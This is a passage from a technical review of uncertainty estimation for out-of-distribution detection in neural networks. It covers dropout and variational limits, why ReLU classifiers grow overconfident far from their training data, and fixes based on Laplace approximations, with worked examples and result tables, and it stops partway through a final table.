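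Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to sampling the posterior. The algorithm treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior probability is high. It gives the ball a random push, uses gradients to simulate its path, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior in the long run. The method does not restrict the distribution to a simple shape, so the prior and the data determine how much the sampled networks differ.

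The method may have to run for a very long time. Each simulated path normally takes many gradient calculations over the whole training set, and a user can't easily tell when the samples have covered the posterior. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used this method as a reference for judging others that need less computation, but only in networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units, because they had difficulty ensuring convergence in larger ones.

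### Whether the spread shrinks as data accumulate

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, as the Gaussian process's variance did when 100 training points shared one location. Osband and colleagues proved that the distribution produced by dropout doesn't change when every training example is repeated the same number of times. Repeating the data this way doesn't change the average training loss, so training arrives at the same weights, and the probability of dropping a unit doesn't depend on the data.

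Osband and colleagues concede that the duplicated dataset is somewhat contrived. Foong and colleagues mention a more technical reply. If the prior stays fixed, the formula for τ requires the weight decay λ to fall as N rises, so a user who follows the theory would use a smaller λ on twice the data.

This answers the proof as stated, but it doesn't make the spread shrink as data accumulate. Consider a network with a single weight m, which dropout keeps with probability p = 0.9, so that the output at x = 1 is m when the weight is kept and 0 otherwise. Every training example has x = 1 and label 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The best weight is m = p/(p + 2λ), and the variance across passes is 0.09m². With λ = 0.45, m is 0.5 and the variance is about 0.02. As the data accumulate and λ falls towards zero, m approaches 1 and the variance rises towards 0.09, so the estimated uncertainty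 at x = 1 grows as the network is trained on more examples of that same input.

A large network can divide the prediction among many units, so dropping a few changes the output little. This reduces the spread of the sampled predictions, but the reduction is unrelated to the number of training examples. Fitting the dropout rate to the data may be a better way to make the spread shrink as examples are added, since the result that it doesn't shrink depends on a fixed rate.

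The criticism is serious, but it does not rule out using the spread for OOD detection. A detector only needs the spread to be larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which can be true even if neither shrinks with more training data. But more data may not reduce the spread on familiar inputs, which is the level that unfamiliar inputs have to exceed.

### The gap between two clusters

If the training data form two clusters with a gap between them, a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and a short enough length scale is uncertain in the gap. For example, with training points at −1 and 1, a length scale of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.01, its variance is about 0.01 at the training points and 0.96 halfway between them.

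Foong and colleagues proved that Monte Carlo dropout can't reproduce this in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided dropout isn't also applied to the inputs. The proof follows from the variance formula given earlier. Each squared ReLU output is zero up to some point and then curves upwards, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex, so the variance between two points can't exceed the larger of its values at those points. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.01 everywhere on the line between them. The rings in D'Angelo and Henning's test pose the same problem, because the empty centre lies between points on opposite sides.

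A similar limit applies to the factorised Gaussian approximation, the most common form of variational inference for neural networks. It gives each weight an independent Gaussian with a learned mean and variance, which doubles the number of parameters. Foong and colleagues proved that, on certain lines such as those through the origin, the variance in the gap can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends. Changing the optimiser or prior can't remove either limit, because no distribution of these kinds has the required shape.

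The underlying cause is that the weights are sampled independently. For a network to be uncertain in the gap and still fit both clusters, a change in one weight has to be offset by changes in others, so that the function varies in the middle but passes through the data at both ends. Independently sampled weights can't offset each other, so any variation that raises the uncertainty in the gap also worsens the fit at the clusters.

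In an experiment by Foong and colleagues, the approximation, rather than the model itself, was responsible for the missing uncertainty between clusters of data. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters in two dimensions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a markedly larger variance in the gap, and agreed almost perfectly with the Gaussian process that such a network becomes when its hidden layer is infinitely wide. Dropout and the factorised Gaussian gave a variance as low in the gap as at the data.

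Linearised Laplace approximations, which allow weights to depend on each other, do better. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty*, Foong and colleagues took standard regression datasets, sorted the examples by one input variable at a time, and held out the middle third for testing. On two datasets, a single ordinary network assigned the held-out labels a log-likelihood dozens or hundreds of units lower than linearised Laplace did, and the factorised Gaussian did about as badly as the single network. On the usual random splits, the factorised Gaussian and linearised Laplace were the two best methods. Random splits therefore don't reveal the problem, and Gal and Ghahramani also used random splits in the regression comparison where they reported good results for dropout.

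In principle, a deeper network removes this limit. Foong and colleagues showed that, with two hidden layers, both dropout and the factorised Gaussian can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance over a bounded region. For the Gaussian case, they let one unit in the second layer compute the desired mean and another compute the desired standard deviation, and multiplied the standard deviation by a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The result does not hold when dropout also applies to the inputs, however deep the network is.

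Training doesn't seem to find these solutions. In networks with up to several hidden layers, both methods often gave standard deviations between the clusters that were about a tenth of the infinitely wide network's, and extra depth didn't help. When Foong and colleagues started from a solution with the right shape, training removed the extra uncertainty in the gap, so the training objective is at least partly responsible.

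Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, prove that deep networks with factorised weights can produce distributions over functions similar to those of shallower networks with more complex weight distributions. They conclude that treating weights as independent is not a severe restriction in deep networks. Foong and colleagues reply that the two groups use different criteria. Farquhar and colleagues judged the approximation partly by performance on classification benchmarks such as ImageNet, while Foong and colleagues compared its variance with that of the exact posterior. Both findings can be true, but only the comparison with the exact posterior directly tests uncertainty in regions without data.

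In a test on data from naval propulsion systems, Foong and colleagues began with five labelled examples and labelled 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest predicted variance. This depends on much the same ability as OOD detection, since the most useful example to label is often the one least like those already labelled. The table gives the final test error, with the error after random selection in brackets. The Gaussian process is again the infinitely wide version of each network.

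| Hidden layers | Gaussian process | Factorised Gaussian | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 (0.12) | 0.94 (0.15) | 0.69 (0.22) |
| 2 | 0.04 (0.13) | 0.46 (0.23) | 0.36 (0.35) |
| 3 | 0.04 (0.15) | 0.35 (0.28) | 0.38 (0.43) |
| 4 | 0.05 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.32) | 0.45 (0.47) |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by variance was far worse than choosing them at random. The factorised Gaussian never picked examples from the clusters nearest the origin, which in this dataset lie between the others. Its error was still twice that of random selection with two layers, and matched it only with four. Dropout roughly matched random selection from two layers on. Both methods caught up partly because random selection's error rose with depth.

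These experiments concern regression with few input variables, where Foong and colleagues say the gap problem is most relevant. In high dimensions, the region between training points can occupy very little of the space, so an unfamiliar photograph is more likely to lie beyond the training points than between two groups of them.

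## Why ReLU classifiers become more confident far from their data

As an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, a standard ReLU classifier's softmax confidence eventually approaches 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for a single trained network. The result also matters for uncertainty estimates that use several sampled ReLU networks, because each one, taken alone, has the same high confidence far from the data.

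### Why confidence tends to 1

A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole network up to its logits. N hidden units have at most 2^N combinations of active units, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes one linear function in each. The regions are convex because each unit's on or off condition amounts to a linear inequality. Convolutions, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling preserve this structure.

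Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor t, so that tx moves outwards along a ray from the origin. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must enter a last one and stay there. In that region the logit of class k is

f_k(tx) = t (v_k · x) + a_k

where the vector v_k and the constant a_k belong to the region. Let c be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over any other class k is

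t (v_c − v_k) · x + (a_c − a_k)

which grows in proportion to t, so the constants eventually stop mattering. The softmax confidence in c is

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead of c over k))

with the sum running over the other classes. Every exponential tends to 0, so the confidence tends to 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same vector v_k in any region. Two classes can then tie for the largest slope only in a negligible set of directions, hence the "almost every" in the result. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition unless its output were constant. This could happen in principle if every unit in the last hidden layer were inactive throughout an outer region. All the slopes there would be zero and confidence would stay constant, but only for inputs in that region.

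Suppose there are two classes and one input variable, x, and that the logits differ by 2x − 1 in the outer region. The confidence is 0.73 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 3 and within a hundred-millionth of 1 at x = 10. If all the training data lay below x = 3, the network would still be more confident at x = 10 than at any training example.

Dividing the logits by a temperature, a common calibration method, slows the rise in confidence but does not stop it. With a temperature of 2, the difference between the logits becomes x − 0.5, and the confidence at the same three points is 0.62, 0.92 and 0.9999. At x = 19.5, it equals the original network's confidence at x = 10.

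At x = 1,000, the logit difference is 1,999, far larger than on any training input, so a simple check for abnormally large logits would catch this input. The softmax probability doesn't show how unusual the difference is, because softmax turns every large difference into a probability near 1. Hein and colleagues' conclusion that techniques operating on the classifier's output can't identify such inputs is therefore too strong if "output" includes the logits.

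### A network whose confidence falls with distance

Not every classifier behaves this way. In a radial basis function network, the logit of class k is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the N training points:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ|x − x_l|²)

Each bump has the same shape as a squared exponential kernel with length scale l, where γ = 1/(2l²). Far from the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are too, and softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

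Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let α be the largest total difference between two classes' weights, Σ_l |α_rl − α_kl|, and let r be the distance to the nearest training point. With K classes, every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε))

With 10 classes, γ = 1, α = 100 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 6.96. Every class probability therefore lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is at least 2.64 units from every training point. The weights hardly affect this distance, since raising α to 10,000 only increases it to 3.40.

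An OOD detector needs this kind of guarantee, which depends on distance from the data instead of from the origin. The guarantee also shares the Gaussian process's problem with pixel distance between images.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Scaling up an image with values between 0 and 1 may push it to the edge of the allowed range long before its ray enters the outer region.

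Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest factor that raised a network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the allowed range, but after these values were clipped, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence on every dataset. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because clipping takes the input off the ray. At a factor of 28, about 96% of the random values exceed the maximum, so the clipped image is nearly white.

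Normalising every input to the same length also prevents confidence from growing with t, because x and tx become the same input. The more usual preprocessing, which subtracts the average training image and divides by a fixed constant, doesn't have this effect.

For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 100, 200 and 300. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that everything after such a layer stays bounded, including the logits. Batch normalisation may not help, because its bounds hold only for the training set and a test input can lie far outside it.

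Even when one network's outputs are bounded, the bound may be enormous. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a stronger result for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on squared error. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network bounds the average output over random initialisations, at every input, by a quantity that depends on the training data. Without layer normalisation, the average output grows without limit for some training sets.

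In a test on real data, Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on proteins below a certain surface area and evaluated them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance in the target, against 31% for the standard network, although the two were almost equal on small proteins. This was a regression task, and they stress that bounded predictions need not be correct. A bound on the logits also does not guarantee low confidence in classification. If the logits of two classes can differ by at most 10, the confidence can still reach 0.99995.

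### Confidence on real images and noise

A network's confidence on unfamiliar but valid images has to be measured. Hein and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks on four datasets and recorded the networks' mean softmax confidence. They made noise images from random or shuffled pixels, which they blurred and then stretched back to full contrast. To make adversarial noise, they started from a noise image and used gradients to search for the image that gave the most confident prediction, changing each pixel by at most 0.3.

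| Trained on | Own test images | Another dataset | Noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.654 (clothing) | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.732 (CIFAR-10) | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.800 (SVHN) | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.570 (SVHN) | 0.614 | 1.000 |

The networks were less confident on other datasets than on their own, so confidence gives some indication of whether an input is familiar. The AUROC was 0.972 for distinguishing MNIST digits from clothing and 0.850 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. In the second case, a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. On adversarial noise, the AUROC was at most 0.035 for all four networks, far worse than chance, because they were more confident about the noise than about almost any real test image.

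Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already produced such images in 2014, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutated images and kept whichever scored highest for each class. After 200 generations, an MNIST network classified the resulting unrecognisable images with a median confidence of 99.99%. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet, where mutating individual pixels gave a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but an encoding that favoured regular patterns reached 88.11% after 5,000.

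A classifier only has to separate the classes, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the region it assigns to a class may be much larger than the region that the training examples occupy. An image deep inside the assigned region can therefore get high confidence without resembling any training example.

Some of these images also fooled networks they had not been evolved to fool. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random initialisation. Both networks gave the same label, with at least 99% confidence, to 27% of the images evolved for MNIST and 6% of those evolved for ImageNet. Images evolved to maximise the average confidence of three different architectures still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Uncertainty estimated by sampling would therefore be low on these images too.

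### Training for low confidence on noise

One way to reduce a single network's overconfidence far from its data is to include unfamiliar inputs in its training. Hein and colleagues proposed two versions. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises the network for confident predictions on them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) first searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point of highest confidence, and applies the penalty there. With this search, training takes about as much computation as standard adversarial training.

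Neither CEDA nor ACET noticeably harmed accuracy on CIFAR-10. Test error was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. The table gives mean confidence for the three CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
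| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

On the noise used in training, both methods lowered confidence to 0.100, the minimum possible with ten classes. They also lowered it somewhat on images of house numbers. But neither made much difference on CIFAR-100 or photos of classrooms, which look more like the training images. CEDA also failed on adversarial noise, so its low confidence at the sampled points didn't extend to nearby points.

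The theorem still applies to a network trained with ACET, because its architecture hasn't changed. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. It rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, which is too large to reach in practice, and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

ACET's robustness is also less certain than these results suggest. A network trained to give flat predictions around noise has gradients close to zero there, so a search that follows gradients can miss images that get confident predictions. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combined several kinds of search and retrained ACET with real images in place of noise. The retrained model's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.993 on unmodified images and 0.046 when the search could change each pixel by up to 0.01.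 Because the training images differed, this doesn't directly retest the original experiment, but it shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack.

### An extra class that dominates far away

Another fix is to add a class for unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen and colleagues had tried this, using their fooling images as training examples for the new class. On ImageNet, retraining lowered the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, evolution still produced images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining, even though fooling images then made up a quarter of the training set.

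An ordinary extra class has a linear logit like the others, so the theorem applies to it as well. Far from the data, whichever class has the steepest slope wins, and nothing ensures that it will be the extra one. Rashid and colleagues changed the formula for that one logit to

z_extra = Σ_j w_j h_j(x)² + b

where the h_j(x) are the outputs of the last hidden layer and every weight w_j is positive. As the hidden outputs grow in proportion to distance, the ordinary logits grow at most linearly while this one grows quadratically. Under a condition similar to the original theorem's, Rashid and colleagues proved that the extra class's probability tends to 1 in almost every direction.

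The proof doesn't establish how far from the data this happens. Suppose the ordinary logits are 2x − 1 and 0, and the extra logit is 0.1x² − 5. At x = 10 the logits are 19, 0 and 5, and the network still assigns the first class a probability of 99.9999%. The extra class becomes more probable than the first only beyond about x = 21.8. Training on unfamiliar examples has to bring that point closer to the data, and Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 miscellaneous images for this.

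They then compared several methods by FPR95, here the share of OOD inputs accepted. The far-away inputs were random images multiplied by 10,000, and the realistic column averages results over six test sets. Outlier exposure trains a network to assign equal probability to every class on a large collection of unrelated images, much as CEDA does on noise.

| Method, trained on CIFAR-10 | Far-away inputs accepted | Realistic inputs accepted |
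|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with squared logit | 0% | 6.0% |

On inputs far from the training data, the ordinary extra class gave very different results from one training run to the next, as the theory implies. On realistic images, it did as well as the squared version. The guarantee far from the data therefore comes from the squared logit, while the good results on realistic images seem to come from having an extra class and training it on other images.

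### Guarantees from density models

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, instead correct the softmax output with explicit density estimates. Their model, called Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), includes a density p_in for familiar inputs and p_out for unfamiliar ones. If s_y(x) is the ordinary softmax probability of class y among K classes, the corrected probability is

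p(y|x) = (s_y(x) p_in(x) + p_out(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

when both kinds of input are equally likely in advance. With ten classes and a softmax confidence of 1, the corrected confidence is 0.99 if p_in is 100 times p_out, 0.55 if the two are equal, and 0.11 if p_out is 100 times p_in. The predicted class stays the same.

Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians, and the Gaussians for unfamiliar inputs are at least twice as wide. Far from the data, the wider Gaussians always dominate, so the class probabilities approach 1/K whatever the ReLU network outputs. Meinke and Hein derived an explicit distance beyond which no class probability can exceed (1 + ε)/K. They measured distance after rescaling by the covariance of the training images.

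They also derived an upper limit on the confidence throughout a ball around any input. To test it, they took noise images and, around each, the largest ball in which CCU's confidence could be at most 1.1 times the minimum. They then searched the same balls for images that fooled other methods. An attack succeeded if it found an image that the method scored as more familiar than the median test image. Attacks on a deep ensemble of five networks succeeded every time on all five datasets, and attacks on Monte Carlo dropout succeeded between 72.5% and 100% of the time. ACET resisted nearly all the attacks, and CCU resisted all of them. The choice of balls favoured CCU, but the images were close to pure noise, which any useful detector ought to reject.

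The density model added little on ordinary OOD images. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was 0.873 for a plain network, 0.953 for outlier exposure and 0.942 for CCU. Meinke and colleagues later explained that Gaussian mixtures aren't powerful enough to give guarantees close to complex image data.

Meinke and colleagues replaced the mixtures with a second, smaller ReLU network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar. Its hidden outputs can't be negative, and its final weights are all negative. Far from the data, the hidden outputs grow linearly with distance, the same growth that makes an ordinary classifier overconfident. Here the negative weights turn that growth into a logit for "familiar" that falls without limit, so each of the combined classifier's K class probabilities approaches 1/K. This doesn't happen in a direction where the hidden outputs stop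 growing, but they found no such direction in the cases they checked.

The second network was also trained to resist small changes to unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, the combined classifier had an accuracy of 94.99%, against 95.01% for a plain network, and an AUROC of 0.983 on images of house numbers. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.01, the combined classifier's AUROC has a proven lower limit of 0.533, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, while the plain network's AUROC was 0.003.

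These repairs all change how a single network computes or learns its predictions. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) instead attributes the overconfidence mainly to ignoring uncertainty about the weights.

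## How much averaging over weights lowers confidence far away

Averaging a two-class ReLU network's predictions over a Gaussian distribution of weights, such as one from a Laplace approximation, keeps its confidence below 1 however far an input lies from the data, although the limit can still be very close to 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved this in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*.

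### Why the limit is below 1

With two classes, only the difference between the two logits matters, so the network can have a single output a. The logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) turns it into a probability. If the weights are random, so is a. Suppose that at some input its distribution is Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The averaged probability is then an integral with no exact formula, but a standard approximation is

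confidence ≈ σ( |m| / √(1 + πv/8) )

The derivation replaces σ(a) with Φ(√(π/8) a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The two curves have similar shapes and the same slope at zero. Averaging Φ over a Gaussian gives another Φ with a wider scale, and converting back to σ gives the formula.

The variance shrinks the logit towards zero but never changes its sign. If m is the trained network's logit, every input keeps the same predicted class, so accuracy doesn't change. Monte Carlo dropout doesn't guarantee this.

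Now multiply an input by a growing factor α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The ray eventually stays in one region, where the network is linear, so m grows in proportion to α. Changing a weight slightly changes the slope of that linear function, and the effect on the logit also grows in proportion to α. The standard deviation of the logit therefore grows like α and the variance v like α². If m is roughly cα and v roughly bα², the 1 under the square root stops mattering, α cancels, and

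confidence → σ( |c| / √(πb/8) )

This is below 1 whenever b is positive. The table works through the case m = 3α with several variances.

| α | v = 0 (one network) | v = α² | v = 25α² | v = α³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.713 | 0.927 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.723 | 0.819 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.723 | 0.617 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.992 | 0.723 | 0.5 |

In the column for v = α², the variance is 10,000 times larger at α = 100 than at α = 1, yet the confidence is higher. Variance can thus grow without bound while confidence keeps rising. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved that this always happens far enough out in networks without bias terms, where confidence rises towards its limit. In this example, a detector that scored inputs by the variance v would flag the distant input, but one that used confidence would rate it as less likely to be out-of-distribution than the input at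 α = 1.

Multiplying the variance by 25 lowers the limit to 0.72, but it also lowers the confidence at α = 1 to 0.71, so the limit is still higher. For the limit to be lower, the variance has to be small at the training data and large elsewhere, and the theorem does not ensure this.

Each draw of the weights gives a network with its own slope, and far away each network assigns a probability close to 1 to one of the two classes. In the limit, the averaged confidence is therefore the share of draws that agree with the majority. With v = α², the slope has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so it is positive in 99.87% of draws. The approximate formula gives 99.2% because Φ and σ differ somewhat in the tails. With v = 25α², the exact share is 72.6% and the formula gives 72.3%.

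### Why the last layer is enough

The same cancellation occurs if only the last layer's weights are random. The earlier layers compute a fixed vector of features h(x), and the logit is w·h(x). If w is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the logit is exactly Gaussian with mean m = μ·h(x) and variance v = h(x)ᵀ Σ h(x). Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to α, so m again grows linearly and v quadratically. With random weights in every layer, we have to approximate the network as linear in its weights to get a Gaussian logit.

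For a random last layer, the theorem gives this bound:

limiting confidence ≤ σ( |μ| / √(πλ/8) )

Here |μ| is the length of the mean weight vector, and λ is the variance of w in the direction where it varies least. The bound can be too loose to be useful. If |μ| is 5 and λ is 0.01, the bound differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁴. With the same |μ|, λ would have to be about 13 to guarantee a limit of at most 0.9. The word "fixes" in the paper's title is therefore stronger than the theorem justifies. The bound for random weights in all layers has an additional factor, which measures how strongly the weights affect the slope. If that factor is zero, the bound guarantees nothing.

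The last layer has the advantage of far fewer weights. ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, computes 2,048 features before its last layer, so for two classes the covariance matrix is only 2,048 by 2,048. For 1,000 classes it would have over two million rows, so a further approximation replaces it with a product of two smaller matrices.

### How the prior variance sets the confidence

In a Laplace approximation, the user can lower the confidence by raising the prior variance s₀² of the weights. In a direction where the training loss has curvature q, the variance of the weights is

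s₀² / (1 + s₀² q)

If q = 4, raising the prior variance s₀² from 1 to 100 raises the posterior variance only from 0.20 to 0.249, but if q = 0, the posterior variance rises from 1 to 100. If the prior variance is near zero, averaging gives nearly the same confidence as the ordinary network.

A larger prior variance, s₀², reduces confidence on familiar inputs too. Choosing s₀² to fit held-out familiar data doesn't solve this, since such data don't measure confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig therefore chose the value that gave good predictions on held-out images and high entropy on images of uniform noise. This takes much less computation than training a network on noise, as in CEDA, because it adjusts one number after training, but the resulting uncertainty doesn't come from Bayes' rule alone.

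The theorem doesn't need Bayes' rule either, since it holds for any Gaussian over the weights with positive variance in every direction. An experiment on toy data used a last layer whose weights had mean zero and equal variance in all directions, regardless of the training set. Confidence far from the data was still a constant below 1, but the predictions near the data lacked structure. Random weights alone therefore explain the behaviour far away, though the training data matter for the uncertainty closer in.

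### Tests on scaled noise and real images

The first tests used pairs of classes that were hard for a network to distinguish. The OOD inputs were 2,000 images of uniform noise with every pixel multiplied by 100. The table gives mean confidence, followed by the AUROC for separating the noise from test images.

| Two classes from | Ordinary: test images | Ordinary: noise | Last-layer Laplace: test images | Last-layer Laplace: noise | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Laplace |
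|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.675 | 0.002 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.764 | 0.506 | 0.113 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.807 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.535 | 0.015 | 0.936 |

In these tests, confidence on noise fell below confidence on familiar images, which the theorem alone doesn't guarantee. Confidence on the familiar images also fell considerably. The approximation leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so extra mistakes can't explain that drop. The noise was also easy to detect, because it was a scaled version of the noise used to choose the prior variance, and a check on the range of pixel values would have flagged it.

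They then tested networks with all the classes, multiplying the noise by 2,000. The last column of the next table gives results for a Laplace approximation over all layers that simplifies each layer's covariance to a product of two smaller matrices. All results are AUROCs averaged over ten runs.

| Trained on | OOD images | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
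| MNIST | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.972 | 0.975 |
| SVHN | Scaled noise | 0.119 | 0.996 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.788 | 0.804 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.842 |

The large improvements are all on scaled noise. On real images, last-layer Laplace gained between 0.006 and 0.018 in these comparisons, and the all-layer version did slightly worse than the ordinary network at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images. Classifying the CIFAR-10 test images took 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network, 1.7 with the last-layer version, and 151 with the all-layer version, which ran 20 sampled networks.

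Last-layer Laplace failed on MNIST with scaled noise, with a mean confidence of 99.9% and an AUROC of 0.096, far worse than chance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig suspect that the covariance was too small, in which case the bound is useless. They write in the main text that all the Bayesian methods performed well far from the data, but this result is an exception.

### Making the variance grow faster

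The mean logit grows linearly with α, so the logit's variance has to grow faster than α² for confidence to fall all the way to an even split. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding infinitely many random ReLU units to a trained network.

In one dimension, the construction places ReLU units at regular intervals along the positive axis. A unit placed at c outputs max(0, x − c). Each unit has an independent Gaussian weight with mean zero, and the variance of the weights shrinks as the units become more closely spaced. At an input x, only the units placed before x are active, and their combined variance tends to

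s² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = s²x³/3

where s² sets the overall scale. The variance is cubic because moving outwards has two effects: the active units grow, and new ones keep becoming active. A finite network runs out of new units. With s² = 1 and units placed only between 0 and 10, the variance at x = 1,000 is 9.9 million, against 333 million when the units continue indefinitely.

A mirror-image set of units covers the negative axis. For inputs with several features, the method averages the variances over the features, so a large value in any one adds uncertainty. The resulting random function is a Gaussian process with mean zero, whose variance is zero at the origin. The user centres and scales the data to lie near the origin, then adds the process's variance to that of the trained network. This requires no retraining and leaves the mean logits unchanged.

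When the variance grows like α³, the quantity inside σ shrinks like 1/√α. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that each class probability then tends to 1/K for any number of classes K, assuming a network linearised in its weights and a multi-class version of the approximate formula. The convergence can be slow. In the example with m = 3α and v = α³, confidence first rises to about 0.95 near α = 1.7 and doesn't fall to 0.55 until about α = 570.

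A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel reaches an even split without cubic growth in variance. Its variance is bounded, but its mean returns to zero away from the data, so even a modest variance is enough. A ReLU network needs cubic growth only because its mean keeps growing. Adding a Gaussian process with this kernel to the network would not change the network's limiting confidence, because a bounded variance becomes negligible next to a mean that grows without limit.

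The two kernels also add uncertainty in different places, because the cubic variance depends on distance from the origin instead of from the training points. If the data form two rings around the origin, as in D'Angelo and Henning's test, the added variance is zero in the empty centre. The training data hardly affect this variance, so it is effectively a fixed function of distance from the origin, which a user could also apply as a separate check.

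### What the extension does on ordinary images

Images with bounded pixel values can't move far enough along a ray for the theorem to matter. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that the version based on input values has little effect near the data. They therefore also apply the cubic variance to the hidden layers' outputs, standardised by their training-set mean and standard deviation. An unfamiliar image may have unusual hidden outputs even if its pixel values are ordinary. Each layer has its own scale s², chosen to fit held-out familiar images, optionally with a penalty for confidence on blurred noise.

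One experiment multiplied 1,000 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100 by increasing factors. With last-layer Laplace alone, confidence never quite fell to an even split across classes, and on MNIST it stayed far above the ideal of 0.1. With the extension, confidence reached the even split on all four datasets at fairly small factors.

The next table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five sets of unscaled OOD images for each training set. Lower is better.

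| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
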